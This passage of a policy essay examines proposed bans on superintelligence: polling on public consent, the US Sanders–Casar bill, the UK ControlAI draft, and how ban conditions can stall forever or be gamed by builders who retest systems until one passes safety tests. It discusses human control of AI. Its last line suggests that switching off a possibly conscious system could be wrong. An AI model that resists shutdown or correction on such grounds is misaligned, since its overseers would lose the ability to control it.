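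Scientists could reach consensus on control, as they have on other hard questions such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, but they would have to agree on a prediction rather than count deaths that had already happened. The Statement also leaves open who counts as a scientist. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that want to build it. Excluding them would mean losing much of that knowledge, and they don't all take their employers' side. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the supporters of Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence.

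Public support is the Statement's closest thing to a governance condition. It addresses one of the five governance problems by giving people who would share the risk a say in whether to take it. But a yes vote wouldn't settle who directs the system afterwards, or how anyone could remove them. In December 1851, in a vote held under repression, the French approved Louis-Napoleon's coup by about 7.4 million to 0.6 million. He ruled for almost nineteen more years and lost power after Prussia captured him in battle.

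### What polls can show about consent

The best-known figure comes from the institute's own polling of 2,000 adults in the weeks before the Statement appeared. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans believe nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this. A random sample of 2,000 has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

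Because of the question's wording, the 64% includes both people who would wait for proof of safety and people who think superintelligence should never exist. Only the first group would support lifting a ban once the proof arrived, so we can't tell from the figure how many people would then support a launch.

The question also includes a benefit of waiting but no drawback. Most people would say that an airline shouldn't fly a new aircraft until engineers have shown it to be safe, but fewer might agree if told it was carrying medicine to an epidemic. To find out whether people accept premise 6, a pollster would have to ask how many years of delayed cures they would tolerate.

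Older polls suggest that people want a pause for different reasons. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and report that about 60% supported the institute's call that year for a six-month pause. If both figures are roughly right, many supporters of the pause were probably worried about something else, such as jobs or false information. They might not see proof that engineers can control the system as a reason to go ahead.

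These polls are good evidence against the claim that the public has already agreed to a race, but much weaker evidence of consent to any particular launch. A patient who consents to surgery knows which operation the surgeon is proposing and can refuse on the day. The people polled had no specific builder, plan or date to consider, and they all lived in a country with about 4% of the world's population.

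### The American bill

In March 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, and his office included the Statement's conditional wording in the text. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Casar introduced on 23 September, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes these other systems as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

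Critics object that the ban would cover far more than superintelligence. In Sanders and Casar's early summary, a system counts if its abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A program that could do the work of a competent accountant, translator and programmer might qualify, though it would be far from able to run the world. According to Stan, the bill as introduced has a narrower definition, which requires the system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is still a much lower threshold than far exceeding the best humans at practically everything.

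Sanders's own description sets a higher bar. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him describing "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. This description would exclude a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, the case where values and governance matter most.

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems people already use. A supporter could fairly reply that a ban has to stop builders before they succeed, but banning useful existing systems increases what people give up by waiting and makes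 premise 6 harder to defend. Casar insists that the bill would not pause all AI, and has said he is excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

If no builder is safe, the ban should apply to the government too. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, their bill would stop any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, which sounds as if it covers everyone. But American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. In 2019 the Supreme Court used that presumption to rule that the Postal Service was not a "person" that could use a particular procedure to challenge a patent. "Entity" may be broad enough to include the Pentagon, but the summary doesn't mention the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Unless the bill's definitions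 clearly include them, government lawyers could argue that a secret military project was legal.

The bill, S. 5493, will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. According to Reason, Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against AI systems that build better AI should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support.

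### The British bill

Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September with the claim that "no company, government or individual knows how" to keep superintelligent AI under human control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The claim applies to every builder, but it concerns only control.

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by its power over the state, not by comparison with human intelligence. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Because the test is what a system could do, even an obedient one controlled by a minister would probably qualify.

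British courts presume that an Act of Parliament doesn't bind the Crown, meaning the state, unless the Act says or clearly implies that it does. ControlAI's draft therefore states that its ban on superintelligence and its restrictions on precursors both bind the Crown. Under the draft, a builder accused of deliberately working on a superintelligence also can't escape conviction by showing that it hoped to benefit people or followed a voluntary safety code. Both provisions fit well with the view that the threshold for enough understanding should be the same for every builder.

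However, the draft's enforcement part, which covers penalties and inspections, has no clause binding the Crown. The Home Secretary, or a public body acting on the Home Secretary's behalf, would also have to authorise inspections. If the Ministry of Defence were secretly building a superintelligence, one minister would have to send inspectors to another minister's laboratory, possibly without a clear legal right of entry.

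ControlAI's draft includes no procedure for lifting the ban, though it does provide for regular reviews of other measures. An emergency order to a company would expire after six months unless the minister renewed it. At least every six months, the government would also have to reassess the precautions it requires of AI developers and tell Parliament which dangers they address and why they are no more restrictive than necessary. Parliament could usefully demand a similar report on the ban.

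The bill is unlikely to become law. Parliament scheduled its second reading for 13 November, a Friday, when bills from backbench MPs often run out of time. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely pass, and the government opposes this one. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is leaving room for narrower measures on national security. Stan reports that the bill's supporters also want Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

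Even a permanent ban can be repealed. Parliament can repeal any Act by a simple majority, and Congress can repeal a law if the president agrees or if two thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Unless a ban states the condition for lifting it, future politicians would have no standard for deciding when to do so. A British government with a majority of one could lift a ban in the week its own scientists reported a breakthrough.

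### A wait that never ends

A vague condition can keep a ban in place long after the reasons for it have gone. Suppose a law bans superintelligence "until humanity understands values well enough", and a commission starts with ten unsolved moral questions and settles two a year. If every two answers raise one new question, the commission will have to answer twenty in all, which will take ten years. If every ten answers raise nine new questions, it will have to answer a hundred, which will take fifty years. If every answer raises a new question, it will never finish.

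Its members would also have reasons to delay. If they approve a launch that goes wrong, they will be blamed, but nobody can identify the patients who died because the members waited another year. This is one way a pause could become the permanent ban that Bostrom fears.

The data-centre bill shows how a clear procedure can help when the standard is vague. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which construction would stop until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people". No law can ensure prosperity, so it is unclear on what grounds Congress would decide. But the halt would end only when a new law expressly ended it, which means builders couldn't resume construction by declaring that the standard had been met.

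Legislators could instead give a ban a sunset clause, which would prevent them from forgetting about it, but they might fail to renew it for reasons unrelated to safety. If there is a 30% chance of deadlock at each deadline, a ban that needs renewal every ten years has about a two-in-three chance of lapsing by accident within thirty years. Someone who fears a permanent mistake more than a long delay should prefer a ban that continues by default, with a compulsory vote every few years on whether to end it.

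### A wait that a builder can end

A condition can also be so easy to meet that an interested party can declare it met. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, if the technology outpaced its safeguards. Sanders's office complains that neither Anthropic nor other companies that made similar promises have taken meaningful steps to honour them. Whether or not that is fair, a company that writes the rule, runs the tests and interprets the results can nearly always find a reason to continue. Roll Call quotes Casar as saying that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

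He gave other industries slightly too much credit. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane later killed 346 people.

A builder can get the result it wants without lying, by testing new versions of a system until one passes. Suppose each version of a dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing a set of safety tests. If the builder tests five slightly different versions and the results are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. The builder could then truthfully announce that its system had met the standard, so an outside judge would need to see the failed tests too.

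The pause in the American bill could end too early or last too long, because neither ending it nor continuing it requires anyone to show that humanity has learned anything. A president who wanted to end it could quickly fill the new department with friends of the industry and publish rules that were clear but weak. One who wanted to continue it could leave a few posts empty.

### Showing that people can undo a decision

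A demonstration that institutions can reverse decisions is harder to fake, because outsiders can see whether the reversal happened. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990 and let international inspectors check its account. That shows a state can give up an enormous power and prove it. But its rulers did so by choice, when the weapons had become more of a burden than a help.

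A better test would involve people who didn't want to give anything up. For example, a court might order an army to stop using its best AI planning system for a month, and inspectors could check whether it obeyed. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, so a state can force a company to give up an AI system, but there is much less evidence that anyone could force a state to do so.

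Failing such a test with today's systems would be strong evidence that the court couldn't restrain people who had a superintelligence, and therefore that humanity isn't ready for one. A country that can't switch off a moderately useful system when its users object shouldn't be trusted with a much more powerful one. Passing the test would prove little about a superintelligence, and there may be no test that could show humanity is ready.

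This approach could also be used to examine values. Before a launch, an outside panel could require the builder to list every irreversible decision it expects to make in the first ten years, such as granting votes to digital minds or dividing up the solar system. The panel would refuse permission if the list included anything that people still seriously dispute. Its members would have to agree on which questions were open, but that is much easier than agreeing on the answers.

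Some questions can't be left open, though. If the system might be conscious, switching it off while philosophers debate the matter could itself be wrong.
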